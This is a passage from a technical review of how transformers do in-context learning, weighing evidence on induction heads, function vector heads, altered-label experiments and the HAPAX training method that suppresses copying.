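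Here is an invented example with two heads, A and B. The figures are few-shot accuracies.

| Heads removed | Each head can replace the other | B can replace A, but A can only partly replace B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| A | 79% | 79% |
| B | 79% | 50% |
| A and B | 15% | 15% |

In the middle column, removing either A or B alone lowers the score by one point, but removing both lowers it by 65. Whichever head is removed second therefore accounts for 64 of those points. Averaging over both orders would assign 32.5 points to each head, which is a reasonable convention, but nothing in the model requires that division.

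Yin and Steinhardt's results rule out anything like the middle column. If induction heads and function vector heads could fully replace each other, accuracy would have held up whichever group the researchers removed. The last column remains possible, with A as the induction heads and B as the function vector heads. There, removing A alone seems harmless, but removing it after B lowers accuracy by 35 points. Induction heads might be a partial backup of this kind. Researchers could test this by removing both groups and checking whether accuracy falls further than when they remove the function vector heads and, instead of the induction heads, an equal number of random heads.

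Backups exist even for the behaviour that defines induction heads. Richard Zhe Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, gave GPT-2 small a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy, and measured how much better it predicted the copy. Removing the five known induction heads cut this advantage by 60.8%. Wang had also used the model's weights alone to group its heads into communities, based on how closely each head's output lines up with what later heads read. Removing one community of 30 heads, which included all five induction heads, cut the advantage by 94.7%, compared with a median of 1.9% for matched sets of random heads. The community's other 25 heads do almost nothing individually.

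Nearly 40% of the copying advantage survived without the induction heads, so removing them does not fully remove induction. Yin and Steinhardt's larger ablations removed 20% of heads, which in GPT-2 small is about 29, nearly as many as in that community. But they ranked heads by individual attention patterns, which may miss heads that take over only when others are removed.

### Heads that cancel out

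When two groups of heads are redundant, removing both has a larger effect than their separate effects suggest, but the combined effect can be smaller when the groups oppose each other. Among candidate function vector heads in three Pythia models, Han-yu Wang found both helpful heads, named writers, and harmful ones, named cancellers.

The models saw four pairs of digits, each with the label A or B, and had to label a fifth pair. In one set of tasks the hidden rule might be that the label is A when the digits add up to more than 7. Wang measured how strongly the model favoured the right label over the wrong one:

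$$R = \ln p(\text{right}) - \ln p(\text{wrong})$$

The unit is the nat. A change of +0.29 nats multiplies the odds of the right label by $e^{0.29}$, or about 1.34. Wang sorted the heads into writers and cancellers on one set of prompts and then removed them on another, by setting their outputs to zero. For these rules in the 410-million-parameter model, the results were:

| Heads removed | Change in $R$ | Accuracy |
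|---|---|---|
| None | | 54.6% |
| 8 writers | −0.25 | 49.4% |
| 6 cancellers | +0.29 | 61.4% |
| All 14 | 0.00 | 57.6% |

Removing all 14 heads does not change $R$ on average, so someone who looked only at $R$ could conclude that these heads have nothing to do with the task.

The cancellation is this exact in only one of the six combinations of model and rule type. In the others, removing both groups lowered $R$ by between 0.13 and 0.78 nats. Even in the 410-million-parameter model, replacing the outputs with their averages instead of zeros changed the combined effect to −0.17. Accuracy was also not far above guessing in any of the models, so they were weak at applying the rules to begin with. But removing cancellers raised $R$ in all six combinations, with either method of removal, so the two groups do seem to oppose each other.

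Wang did not select heads with the standard function vector score, and it is unclear how many cancellers were among the heads that Yin and Steinhardt removed. Probably few were near the top of their function vector list, because heads score higher on that measure when they raise the probability of the right answer. Induction heads are selected whether they help or hurt. A group of them could include both kinds and show a small net effect, so "no worse than removing random heads" would not mean that each head had no effect. Measuring each head's effect separately, with its sign, would help distinguish heads that offset each other from heads that do nothing.

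A head's role can also depend on the task. Wang removed the six cancellers found with the digit rules while the same model was giving antonyms. The score of the correct answer fell by 1.56 nats, so the heads that had worked against the right label under the digit rules were supporting the right word in the antonym task.

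## Evidence from altered demonstrations: recognising a task and learning one

Researchers can also study in-context learning without examining the model's internals. They test whether one part of a prompt matters by changing it and checking whether the model's answers change. They usually change the labels, and keep the layout, the query and the number of demonstrations the same.

The table gives four versions of the demonstrations in a film-review prompt that ends with the query "Warm and funny". The last two columns give the answer to expect from a model that relies only on task recognition (identifying the task or its possible answers) or only on task learning (working out from the demonstrations which input goes with which answer).

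| Labels | "A joy from start to finish" | "Two hours I want back" | Recognition only | Learning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | positive | negative | positive | positive |
| Random | coin toss | coin toss | positive | no consistent answer |
| Flipped | negative | positive | positive | negative |
| Meaningless | foo | bar | foo or bar, at random | foo |

Altered labels can help distinguish recognising a task from learning one, which correct labels cannot do, and they also help test the candidate mechanisms. A literal induction head, copying whatever followed the earlier colons, should make all the demonstrated labels more likely, whatever the review says. It could help with recognition but could not determine whether "foo" or "bar" fits a given review. Label retrieval copies from the demonstrations most like the query, so it should reproduce flipped and meaningless labelling schemes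 but do badly with random labels. A function vector for "judge the sentiment" should still work with random labels but could not supply the pairing of "foo" and "bar" with sentiments.

### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested six language models, from 774 million parameters up to GPT-3's 175 billion, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. They gave each model 16 demonstrations and then replaced the correct labels with random ones. Performance fell by only 0–5 percentage points for nearly all models, although the researchers had expected correct labels to matter, as they do in ordinary training. The average drop was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

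Other features of the demonstrations mattered more. When the researchers replaced the texts with random sentences from an unrelated source, performance usually fell by 3–16 points. Using random English words as labels lowered performance by 5–16 points when models predicted the label from the text in the usual way. Giving the texts without labels, or the labels without texts, was about as bad as giving no demonstrations at all. So the models benefited from the kind of text, the set of labels and the layout, and hardly at all from how texts and labels were paired. Min and colleagues concluded that, on a strict definition of learning, language models "do not learn new tasks at test time".

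Some drops were much larger than the averages. GPT-J's score fell by nearly 14 points on a set of sentences from financial news, and by nearly 10 points on classification when every label was wrong. Even with correct labels, several of the models barely beat guessing on many classification datasets, so their scores could not fall much.

A more basic problem with the strict conclusion is that random labels follow no rule. Even a model that can learn a pairing has nothing to learn from them, so it may fall back on its training. The experiment is good evidence that models can do the task without a correct pairing. To test whether they can use one, researchers need labels that follow a consistent rule the model doesn't already know.

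### Meaningless labels

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, introduced the distinction between task recognition and task learning. They define a model as using only recognition if

$$p(y \mid x, (x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_K,y_K)) = p(y \mid x, \{x_1,\dots,x_K\}, \{y_1,\dots,y_K\})$$

where $x$ is the query, $y$ a possible answer, and $x_i$ and $y_i$ the text and label of demonstration $i$. The right-hand side still has all the texts and all the labels, but not which label went with which text. Such a model would answer the same way if someone shuffled the labels.

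The researchers used random labels to measure task recognition. To measure task learning, they replaced the labels with numbers, letters or symbols. Because models tend to associate "0" with "negative", the researchers drew a new assignment of numbers to classes for every query. They tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on 16 classification datasets.

Accuracy with random labels stayed roughly flat as models grew and as prompts got longer, and it was above guessing even in the smallest models. With eight demonstrations, the 350-million-parameter GPT-3 model beat guessing by about 10 points and the OPT model of the same size by about 5. With meaningless labels, by contrast, small models were mostly less accurate than with random labels, and extra demonstrations barely helped. In the largest models, accuracy with meaningless labels rose with each increase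 in demonstrations, and by 32 it was well above accuracy with random labels. The largest GPT-3 and OPT models needed only 16 demonstrations to do as well with meaningless labels as with correct ones.

This explains much of the earlier result. Most of Min and colleagues' experiments used models with 13 billion parameters or fewer, and Pan and colleagues also found that models of this size performed about as well with random labels as with correct ones. The gap in performance grew with model size and the number of demonstrations.

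The prompts with meaningless labels also left out the natural-language description of the task. The missing description could therefore account for part of any drop in performance from correct to meaningless labels, and the growth in performance with model size may be more informative than the drop. That growth was slower on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, than on sentiment.

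If recognition and learning are separate abilities, they might also develop separately. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tracked both through training and found that they compete, and that stronger competition was associated with worse in-context learning. An adaptive combination of two small models outperformed a single model with more than twice the parameters.

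### Flipped labels and model size

Flipped labels are a harder test, because the model has to go against what the words mean. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI and Google models 16 demonstrations of each class and flipped a growing share of the labels. They marked the answers against the true labels, so a model's accuracy would fall from 80% to 20% if it followed the flipped demonstrations perfectly.

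OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with all labels flipped. Suppose it answered a share $s$ of queries from the demonstrated pairing and the rest from its training, and that either method gives its intended answer a share $r$ of the time. With two labels, accuracy on flipped prompts is

$$a = (1-s)\,r + s\,(1-r), \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{r-a}{2r-1}$$

With $r = 0.903$ and $a = 0.225$, $s$ is about 0.84. The estimate is crude because the accuracies are averages over six datasets, but the model apparently followed the prompt most of the time.

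Small models barely changed their answers when the labels in the demonstrations were flipped. GPT-3's accuracy fell to about the level of guessing, but not below it, even at 175 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues therefore counted every GPT-3 model as "small", which makes their claim about size slightly circular. OpenAI also had not published the sizes of its newer models. Google's PaLM models are better evidence because they share their training data and differ only in size. Their accuracy fell as low as 31% with flipped labels.

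Training matters as well as size. Google had trained a second set of PaLM models to follow instructions. None of these scored below chance on flipped labels, but they did better than the originals when the labels were "foo" and "bar". The 8-billion-parameter version gained 9.6 points there, nearly matching the ordinary 62-billion-parameter model. Instruction training seems to have made the models better at learning to pair inputs with labels, but even more reliant on the ordinary meanings of words.

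Some tasks with meaningless labels needed very large models. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM was close to guessing at 8 and 62 billion parameters and well above it at 540 billion. On easier tasks, including film reviews, even small models could beat guessing. Another test used lists of 16 numbers, labelled according to a hidden linear rule. The largest of OpenAI's Codex models beat guessing by 19 points, while the smaller ones beat it by 9 at most. A model could hardly recognise that particular rule from training, so this is some of the best behavioural evidence that large models learn pairings from a prompt.

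### Newer models

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, repeated the flipped-label test on eight open models with 1–12 billion parameters and up to eight demonstrations. He concludes that models of this size cannot flip their labels, because their "semantic override rate" was exactly zero. But he counts an override only when an answer matches both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible. The accuracies are much more informative. These are for film reviews with eight demonstrations, and the last column applies the formula above:

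| Model | Correct labels | Flipped labels | Estimated share of answers following the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 84.2% | 66.9% | 25% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 90.7% | 81.6% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 93.1% | 63.0% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-trained | 92.5% | 47.4% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 91.9% | 37.4% | 65% |

The base Llama model followed the flipped labels more often than not with eight demonstrations. Its accuracy was still falling as the number of demonstrations grew, from 66.4% with four to 37.4% with eight, and Wei and colleagues had used 32. The prompts also began by telling the model to classify the sentiment as positive or negative, which contradicts the flipped demonstrations and may partly explain why the instruction-trained version flipped less.

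The prompt had less influence on other tasks. On pairs of questions from the website Quora, with every demonstration's label flipped, the instruction-trained Llama scored 71.6%, far above its 40.6% with no demonstrations and not much below its 78.4% with correct ones. The 31-point gain presumably came from learning what kind of answer to give. On news topics, the altered demonstrations mostly confused the same model. Krishna Kumar rotated four labels, so that "world" became "sports" and so on. The model then gave the true label 43.9% of the time, the rotated label 20.8%, and an answer that was wrong under either rule about 35%.

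*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports better results for small models. All the models in its flipped-label experiments learned the new pairings, including two with only about 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters. The larger of the two, Mamba2, is a state-space model, which carries earlier text forward in a compressed running state instead of looking back at it with attention. So a model can learn a flipped pairing without induction heads, which are by definition attention heads, though transformers may learn it differently.

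Random labels can also reduce accuracy more than they did in 2022. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) had models classify descriptions of animals as dogs, cats, birds or fish. In three models with 1–8 billion parameters, accuracy fell from 78–92% with balanced, correct labels to 45–73% with random ones. The drop was 5 points for Llama 3.2 1B and 32 for Pythia 1B. When all eight demonstrations had the same wrong label, accuracy was zero.

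Liu argues that models treat the demonstrated labels as a complete list of permitted answers. In a simpler dog-or-cat version of the task, with labels drawn from five nonsense words, four models put 42–67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Literal induction would have much the same effect. But when the labels were "cat", "bird" and "fish", Qwen3-8B still gave "dog", which was not on the list, a probability of 41% for descriptions of dogs. The model had apparently recognised that the answers were animals.

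The broad pattern has therefore held up, but the size at which models start to follow a new pairing depends on the model's training, the task and the number of demonstrations. None of these newer tests used models with more than 12 billion parameters, so they don't show how the far larger models of 2026 respond.

### Similar behaviour, different mechanisms

Even a sound test can produce an ambiguous score. The instruction-trained Llama scored 47.4% on film reviews with flipped labels, which could mean that it followed the prompt for about half the reviews and its training for the rest, or that it was guessing.

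Success is ambiguous too. A model that correctly answers "foo" might have found similar reviews in the prompt and copied their label, a process that resembles the circuit Gao and Gao traced for arbitrary labels. Or it might have recognised the task as sentiment classification, inferred that "foo" stands for "positive", and judged the review as it would have anyway. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that what they call learning could be "an advanced form of 'task recognition'".

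Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) found in *Illusion or Algorithm?* that Pythia models can continue patterns of random tokens, which they are unlikely to have memorised, but do worse when the tokens are rare. The textbook induction circuit should work equally well for any token, so either real induction heads differ from the textbook version or other components contribute, and accuracy alone cannot show which.

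### Looking for recognition and learning inside the model

Yang, Cho and Inoue tried to connect the two abilities to particular attention heads in six models with 3–34 billion parameters. Their method uses the last step of a transformer, where the model scores every possible next token $y$ by taking the dot product of the final residual stream and a vector $w_y$ for that token. The vectors for a task's labels span a small subspace, which is a plane if there are two labels.

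The recognition score of a head measures how much of its output $a_h$ lies in that subspace:

$$R_h = \lVert P a_h \rVert$$

where $P$ projects a vector onto the subspace. The learning score measures how far the head favours the right label $y^*$ over the wrong ones within it:

$$L_h = \frac{1}{R_h}\cdot\frac{1}{|Y|-1}\sum_{y' \neq y^*} a_h \cdot (w_{y^*} - w_{y'})$$

where $Y$ is the set of labels. Here is an invented example in three dimensions, with $(1,0,0)$ as the vector for "positive", which is the right answer, and $(0,1,0)$ as the vector for "negative":

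| Head output | Recognition score | Learning score | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(3, 3, 0)$ | 4.2 | 0 | Raises both labels equally |
| $(1, -1, 4)$ | 1.4 | 1.4 | Favours the right label |
| $(-3, -3, 0)$ | 4.2 | 0 | Lowers both labels equally |

The last row shows a weakness in the recognition score. Because the score has no sign, a head that suppresses the labels can score as high as one that promotes them. Strength also affects the recognition score but not the learning score, which divides it out. Some of the separation between the two groups of heads may come from this difference in scoring.

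In Llama-3-8B, the top 10% of induction heads rank on average at about the top 20% for task recognition but only the top 50% for task learning. Randomly chosen heads would also average 50%, so by this measure, knowing that a head is an induction head barely helps predict whether it favours the right label.

The researchers then removed the top 3% of heads of each kind, using eight demonstrations and seven classification datasets. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that came from the label set fell from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy collapsed with it. Removing induction heads had a similar effect. Removing the learning heads cut accuracy by about 30%, but most answers were still valid labels. Combining these removals with altered prompts gave an even more useful test:

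| Change to the demonstrations | Recognition heads removed | Learning heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Letters of the texts scrambled | Large drop in accuracy | Little effect |
| Labels replaced with numbers | Little effect | Accuracy drops as usual |
| Labels flipped | Accuracy close to zero | Accuracy rises |

The flipped-label result is the most convincing. If the learning heads only applied what the model already knew about film reviews, removing them should have lowered accuracy. Accuracy rose instead, which suggests that the heads had been using the misleading pairing from the prompt.

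The result for numbers is harder to interpret. The recognition heads stop mattering, which Yang, Cho and Inoue attribute to the change in the set of labels. But in the Llama models, removing the recognition heads found with film reviews also brought accuracy close to zero on a task with the labels "true" and "false". If the heads carry over from "positive" and "negative" to "true" and "false", it isn't clear why they don't carry over to "0" and "1".

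### What lines up with what

The finding about induction heads depends on an unusual test for them. Yang, Cho and Inoue scored each head by how much it attended from the final colon to the labels in the demonstrations, instead of using repeated random tokens. Function vector heads and recognition heads also attend to those labels, while learning heads attend mostly to the query. Some of the overlap between induction heads and recognition heads therefore follows from the choice of test.

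This may also help explain the conflict with Crosbie and Shutova's results on letter patterns. They chose their induction heads using random tokens, so the two papers may describe partly different sets of heads.

"Task recognition" has changed meaning as well. For Pan and colleagues, it includes using knowledge from training to choose an answer, so a model can recognise a task and score well above chance even when the demonstrations have random labels. For Yang, Cho and Inoue, it covers only finding the set of labels, and they expect a model without its learning heads to guess among them. A head that uses only knowledge from training to label a review positive would count towards recognition under the first definition but could get a high learning score under the second. Induction heads have a much smaller role if they do "recognition" only in the narrower sense, since supplying "positive"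 and "negative" as options does not help the model choose between them.

Recognition may also seem important partly because the studies used classification, where any answer outside a short list of labels is wrong. When Yang, Cho and Inoue added the outputs of recognition heads to prompts without demonstrations, classification accuracy rose to about the few-shot level. Adding the outputs of learning heads usually helped less, but it worked better in most of the models when the task was to write a film review with a given sentiment.

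They also tried one prompt without a short list of labels, which asked for a country's capital and then the opposite of an adjective. Removing the learning heads for one task barely affected performance on the other, but removing the recognition heads for either task hurt performance on both. The recognition heads, which identify the set of possible answers, seem to be shared even between capitals and antonyms, which may be why researchers find them so easily.

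## Evidence from training models with less copying

Removing an attention head from a finished model can show that the model relies on that head. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, it cannot show that the capability developed because the head formed. A model could need a head while it is learning a capability and no longer need it once training is finished. Induction heads might have played this role in in-context learning, especially since Yin and Steinhardt found that many function vector heads started out as induction heads.

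To test whether induction heads must form before a model can learn from demonstrations, researchers can train a model in which these heads barely form and check whether it can still do so. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) did this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* with a training method they call HAPAX, after the linguistic term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

### Taking away the reward for copying

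Şahin and colleagues trained two models with 1 billion parameters, from the same starting weights and on the same 41.7 billion tokens. The ordinary model learned from its loss at every position. For the other, the researchers ignored the loss wherever the current pair of tokens had already appeared earlier in the text. If $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of positions that remain, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{U}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{U}} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

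In the sequence A B C A B C, the rule masks the fifth and sixth positions, because "A B" and "B C" are repeats. The fourth position still counts toward the loss, because A had not followed C before. Overall, the rule masked 31.7% of the tokens. These tokens stayed in the model's context but did not count toward the loss.

Repeated pairs are a sensible target, because Aoyama and colleagues had found that induction heads depend strongly on how often and how reliably such pairs recur. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, had a similar success in a language model with only 3 million parameters. They estimated how each part of the model would respond to small changes in the training data:

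$$d\mu = \chi\, dh$$

Here $h$ describes how much weight each kind of data gets, $\mu$ describes the model's internal structure, and $\chi$ describes how $\mu$ responds to changes in $h$. Inverting $\chi$ gives the change in data that should produce a desired change in structure. Upweighting the tokens most closely tied to the induction circuit made the circuit form earlier, and downweighting them delayed or prevented its formation.

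More direct methods of reducing copying failed. When Şahin and colleagues penalised the attention pattern of induction heads, the model learned to copy by attending one position further along. When they reset the weights of each induction head as it formed, a model with 160 million parameters developed about three times as many induction heads as usual.

HAPAX removes the reward for copying and also trains the model not to copy, which matters for interpreting the results. Suppose A was followed by B earlier in a text, and A has just appeared again. If B comes next, HAPAX masks that position. If anything else comes next, the position counts toward the loss, and copying B would be a mistake. So the literal induction rule gives a wrong answer at every position that counts.

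### How much copying remained

To measure copying, the researchers gave the models 25 random tokens, repeated the first 24, and checked whether the models predicted the last one. After 5,000 training steps, the ordinary model was right 93.7% of the time and the masked model 13.3%. A third model, with the same number of positions masked at random, scored 93.5%, so the loss of copying came from which positions were masked rather than how many.

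At the end of training (step 19,900), the masked model's accuracy was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. If the ordinary model stayed near its earlier score, the masked model's accuracy was around 30%, so some copying ability seems to have returned.

In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 attention heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80%. Only one head did in the masked model, and it developed gradually. Scores on random tokens are weak evidence of what a head does in natural text, as *Some common confusion about induction heads* warns, but the masked model also became worse at continuing repeated passages from Wikipedia.

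Many of the masked model's remaining matching heads did not copy. Of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, six made the repeated token less likely, compared with two of the top ten in the ordinary model. This is expected from training against copying, because a head has to find the earlier continuation before it can suppress it.

Once a model has previous-token heads, some matching may also arise with almost no further training. Şahin and colleagues took the output of an early layer that contained previous-token heads but no strong induction heads, and inserted it into an untrained model. The highest prefix-matching score in later layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Previous-token heads also serve other purposes, such as joining pieces of words, so removing the reward for copying would not remove this part of the induction circuit.

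### Tasks whose answers are not in the prompt

The main test used 34 abstractive tasks, meaning tasks in which the model must produce the answer instead of copying it from the input. They included capitals, plurals and translation, with five demonstrations each. These are the average accuracies at the end of training:

| Type of task | Ordinary model | Masked model | Ordinary, answer excluded | Masked, answer excluded |
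|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and word length (8 tasks) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Grammar and word meaning (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Classifying whole passages (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
| All 34 | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

In the last two columns, the researchers chose demonstrations whose answers differed from the correct answer to the query. This matters because some tasks have so few possible answers that copying can be mistaken for understanding. In one task, the model has to name the instrument a musician plays, from only four possible answers. If all four were equally common, a model that repeated the answer from a random demonstration would be right 25% of the time. The ordinary model scored 23.9%, but it scored 0% when the right answer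 was kept out of the demonstrations.

The masked model did better on 13 of the 22 tasks with statistically significant differences under the usual conditions, and on 26 of 28 when the right answer was excluded from the demonstrations. The second result is weak evidence that less copying improves in-context learning, because the test gives the masked model an advantage. The model was trained to avoid repeating earlier continuations, and every demonstrated answer is wrong when the right one is excluded. Its average rose from 19.5% to 22.1% with the right answer excluded, which is hard to explain unless avoiding repetition helped.

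Sentiment is the clearest case. It has only two labels, so excluding the right one means that all five demonstrations have the wrong one. The ordinary model's accuracy fell from 64.6% to 2.7%, while the masked model's rose from 17.4% to 36.8%. A model could do well here by choosing the label missing from the demonstrations, without judging the sentence.

The more convincing results come from tasks where the answer rarely appears in the demonstrations. Under the usual conditions, the masked model beat the ordinary one on past tenses (78.2% to 55.3%), plurals (76.6% to 63.9%) and capitals (42.3% to 29.6%). Some of its lead may come from not repeating a demonstrated answer by mistake, but a model that had failed to learn these tasks could not have scored 78% just by avoiding repetition. Accuracy on most tasks also improved when the models saw five demonstrations instead of one, so they were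 using the demonstrations.

The two models also acquired these abilities at about the same time. In two more pairs of models with different random seeds, accuracy with the answer excluded stayed below 3% until step 3,000 and then rose in both. The ordinary models' token-loss difference had already peaked at step 1,600. So the usual jump comes before abstractive learning, as a prerequisite would, but the masked models learned on a similar schedule without it.

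A larger pair of models, with 2.8 billion parameters each, gave similar results. Under the usual conditions, the masked model averaged 25.2% and the unmasked model 23.0%. With the answer excluded, the masked model did better on all 29 tasks where the difference was significant.

### A stricter version

Exact matching misses some copying. For example, "National" with a space in front and "National" without one are different tokens, but their starting vectors are very similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.84, where 1 means the same direction. A model could still learn to copy one as the other. Şahin and colleagues therefore trained another 1-billion-parameter model in which any two tokens with a similarity above 0.3 counted as a match. This masked 52.5% of the text and reduced random copying by 89%.

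The strict model averaged 10.9% on the abstractive tasks, about half the ordinary model's 20.6%, and did better on only 7 of the 24 tasks with significant differences. With the answer excluded, it did better on 16 of 26, but its average was still lower (12.8% against 15.1%). It nearly matched the ordinary model on capitals (29.1% against 29.6%) and did better on translation, but its accuracy on plurals was only 23.4%.

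This could mean that abstractive learning suffers once copying really disappears, as a defender of induction heads might argue, or that the model simply got less training. The researchers deliberately set the threshold low enough to remove too much, so the strict rule also discards a lot of text that has nothing to do with copying. They didn't train a model with 52.5% of its tokens masked at random, so the two effects can't be separated. The capital-city result still shows that a model trained with very little copying can do at least one abstractive task.

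### What token-loss difference tracks

The same models can be used to test token-loss difference, the measure that made induction heads look so important. If it tracks in-context learning in general, it should rise in the masked model as that model learns capitals and past tenses. In the additional pairs of models, the ordinary models' score rose to 0.45 and then settled at 0.42. The masked models' score stayed near zero until step 1,800 and then became negative.

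Later positions contain more repeats, which HAPAX does not train the model to predict and to some extent discourages it from predicting. This is a simpler explanation for the negative score than harm from the extra context. The score gets worse even as the model improves at few-shot tasks.

Şahin and colleagues then recalculated the measure using only texts in which copying could not predict either the 50th or the 500th token. On these texts, the ordinary model's score improved gradually, without a sudden jump, and was about the same as the masked model's. The masked model had a lower loss at both positions.

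This supports the suspicion that the jump mostly reflects models learning to predict repeated text. If forming induction heads had broadly improved how the ordinary model used context, some of the jump should have remained after the researchers removed the repeats.

### Adding copying to the training text

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, instead added text designed to exercise induction heads and tested whether this made models learn better from demonstrations. Each snippet had 20 random tokens, a space, and then the same tokens again, in either the original or reverse order. They trained models on natural text alone, or on natural text with repeated snippets, reversed snippets, or a mixture of both. At the start of training, a snippet came before about half of the natural passages, and this share fell steadily to zero.

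They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, giving every regime the same amount of computation at each size. The snippets therefore took the place of some natural text. The results for the largest models were:

| Training text | 14 standard benchmarks | 19 simple few-shot tasks | Change on simple tasks without top induction heads | Change without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
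| Natural only | 24.2% | 20.0% | −19.5% | −4.0% |
| With repeated snippets | 23.9% | 15.2% | −14.5% | −2.6% |
| With reversed snippets | 23.6% | 14.7% | −12.9% | +0.7% |
| With both | 24.3% | 14.9% | −8.7% | −4.0% |

The last two columns are relative changes, so −19.5% means accuracy fell from about 20% to 16%. For these tests, Sabry and Belz disabled either the strongest induction head or a random head in each layer.

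The snippets made almost no difference on the standard benchmarks. On the simple tasks, the largest model did clearly better when trained on natural text alone. That version also relied most on its induction heads, which Sabry and Belz call "load-bearing". They suggest that early training on copying might create several redundant heads, so losing the strongest ones matters less. They are right that a mechanism can become easier to detect without becoming more useful.

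The study is weaker evidence against induction heads than it first appears. Training on the snippets raised the head counts only in the smaller models, although Sabry and Belz write that it reliably increased induction-head activity. Among the top heads in each layer, the number with a positive copying score rose from 3 to 5 at 0.13 billion parameters and from 7 to 8 at 0.5 billion, in the best-performing snippet regime at each size. At 1 billion parameters, the natural-text model had 12 such heads and the best snippet-trained model had 6. This was the only size at which performance clearly differed, and the model with more induction heads did better.

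The displaced text could also explain some of the difference, because every snippet-trained model was worse at predicting natural text. The researchers acknowledge that this may have contributed to the results. In 10 of the 19 simple tasks, the answer is a word from a list in the prompt, such as the first or the last in alphabetical order, and none of the 19 involves translation, capitals or antonyms. The study is therefore better evidence about tasks that use copying than about abstractive ones.

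Kapl and colleagues grew a model by copying its layers, which also copied its induction heads. With eight demonstrations, their grown 3-billion-parameter model was about 7% more accurate than an ordinary one on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But duplicating layers copies everything in them, so the gain may not come from the induction heads. Neither study isolates the effect of having more induction heads, whereas HAPAX comes close to isolating the effect of having fewer.

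### Could induction still have been necessary?

HAPAX reduced matching without eliminating it, and one strong head might be enough, as it was in Singh and colleagues' image-labelling model. The masked language model copied poorly even with its strong head in place, so that head clearly wasn't serving its usual function, but it might have helped in some other way. The experiment is good evidence that abstractive learning can develop without much copying, and weaker evidence that it can develop without matching.

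HAPAX also doesn't rule out fuzzy induction. The basic rule masks only exact repeats, so training still rewards the model for using a related phrase from earlier in the text. Function vector heads and the word-copying heads described by Feucht and colleagues both developed in the masked model. The experiment is therefore evidence against the claim about heads that pass the random-token test, but it provides little evidence against the broader claim.

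A model may also learn to do in-context learning another way when its usual way is blocked, and there is some evidence that this happened. When Şahin and colleagues disabled the two strongest previous-token heads, the ordinary model's accuracy fell almost to zero, but the masked models lost accuracy more gradually. The ordinary model's in-context learning seems to rely more on a component that induction heads also use. HAPAX therefore shows that the usual surge of induction heads is not necessary for in-context learning, but the surge may still contribute when it happens.

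The timing limits how large that contribution could be. If induction heads normally made abstractive learning appear substantially earlier, it should have appeared later in the masked model, but it did not. The masked model's tendency to avoid repetition could have raised its score enough to hide a short delay, but probably not a long one.

The models' small size is a more serious limitation. Even the ordinary 1-billion-parameter model got only 0.7% of antonyms and 4.3% of translations right, so on many tasks there was little in-context learning to preserve or lose. Training also stopped at step 19,900, long before function vector heads stopped strengthening in the Pythia models that Yin and Steinhardt followed. Larger models, or models trained for longer, might depend on induction heads in ways that these experiments could not detect.

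The paper's title has also become more cautious. The first version, from November 2025, was titled *In-Context Learning Without Copying*, but the model could still copy some of the time, so "Beyond Copying" fits the results better.

### Tasks whose answers are in the prompt

The evidence supports the original claim much more strongly on extractive tasks, where the answer is somewhere in the input. Şahin and colleagues tested 28 of these tasks. The ordinary 1-billion-parameter model was better on 23 of the 24 tasks with significant differences, and the ordinary 2.8-billion-parameter model was better on all 28.

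On some tasks, the masked model's accuracy was much lower. The ordinary model scored 94.9% on choosing the first of three words, while the masked model scored 19.1%. On finding a person's name in a sentence, accuracy fell from 72.0% to 19.9%. It fell only slightly, from 63.4% to 60.2%, on picking the colour from a list that otherwise contained animals, perhaps because a model can do this by meaning. But that explanation is incomplete, because accuracy on picking the fruit from a list of animals fell from 43.7% to 17.7%.

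We would expect these drops in performance if extractive learning depends on induction heads, but they probably overstate the dependence. Choosing one of the three words at random would be right a third of the time, so the masked model's score of 19.1% suggests that it was avoiding words from the prompt as well as failing to find the right one. Researchers could reduce this problem by ignoring the loss whenever the current token has appeared before, whatever follows it. That would neither reward nor punish literal copying, but it would discard much of the text, since common words and punctuation recur often.

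## Evidence from small models and mathematical constructions

When researchers study a model trained on web text, they don't know exactly what it learned from training or what the best possible answer to a prompt would be. Many therefore train small transformers on data they generate themselves, so that they can calculate what each candidate strategy would predict and check which one the network matches. Some also write a transformer's weights by hand to prove that it can run a particular algorithm. Both methods have produced unusually clear explanations of in-context learning in small models, but researchers know much less about how well those explanations apply to large models.

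### Counting and recognising

A Markov chain is a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. A simple example is the weather in two imaginary climates that have only sunny and rainy days. Tomorrow's weather is the same as today's 90% of the time in the steady climate and 10% of the time in the changeable one.

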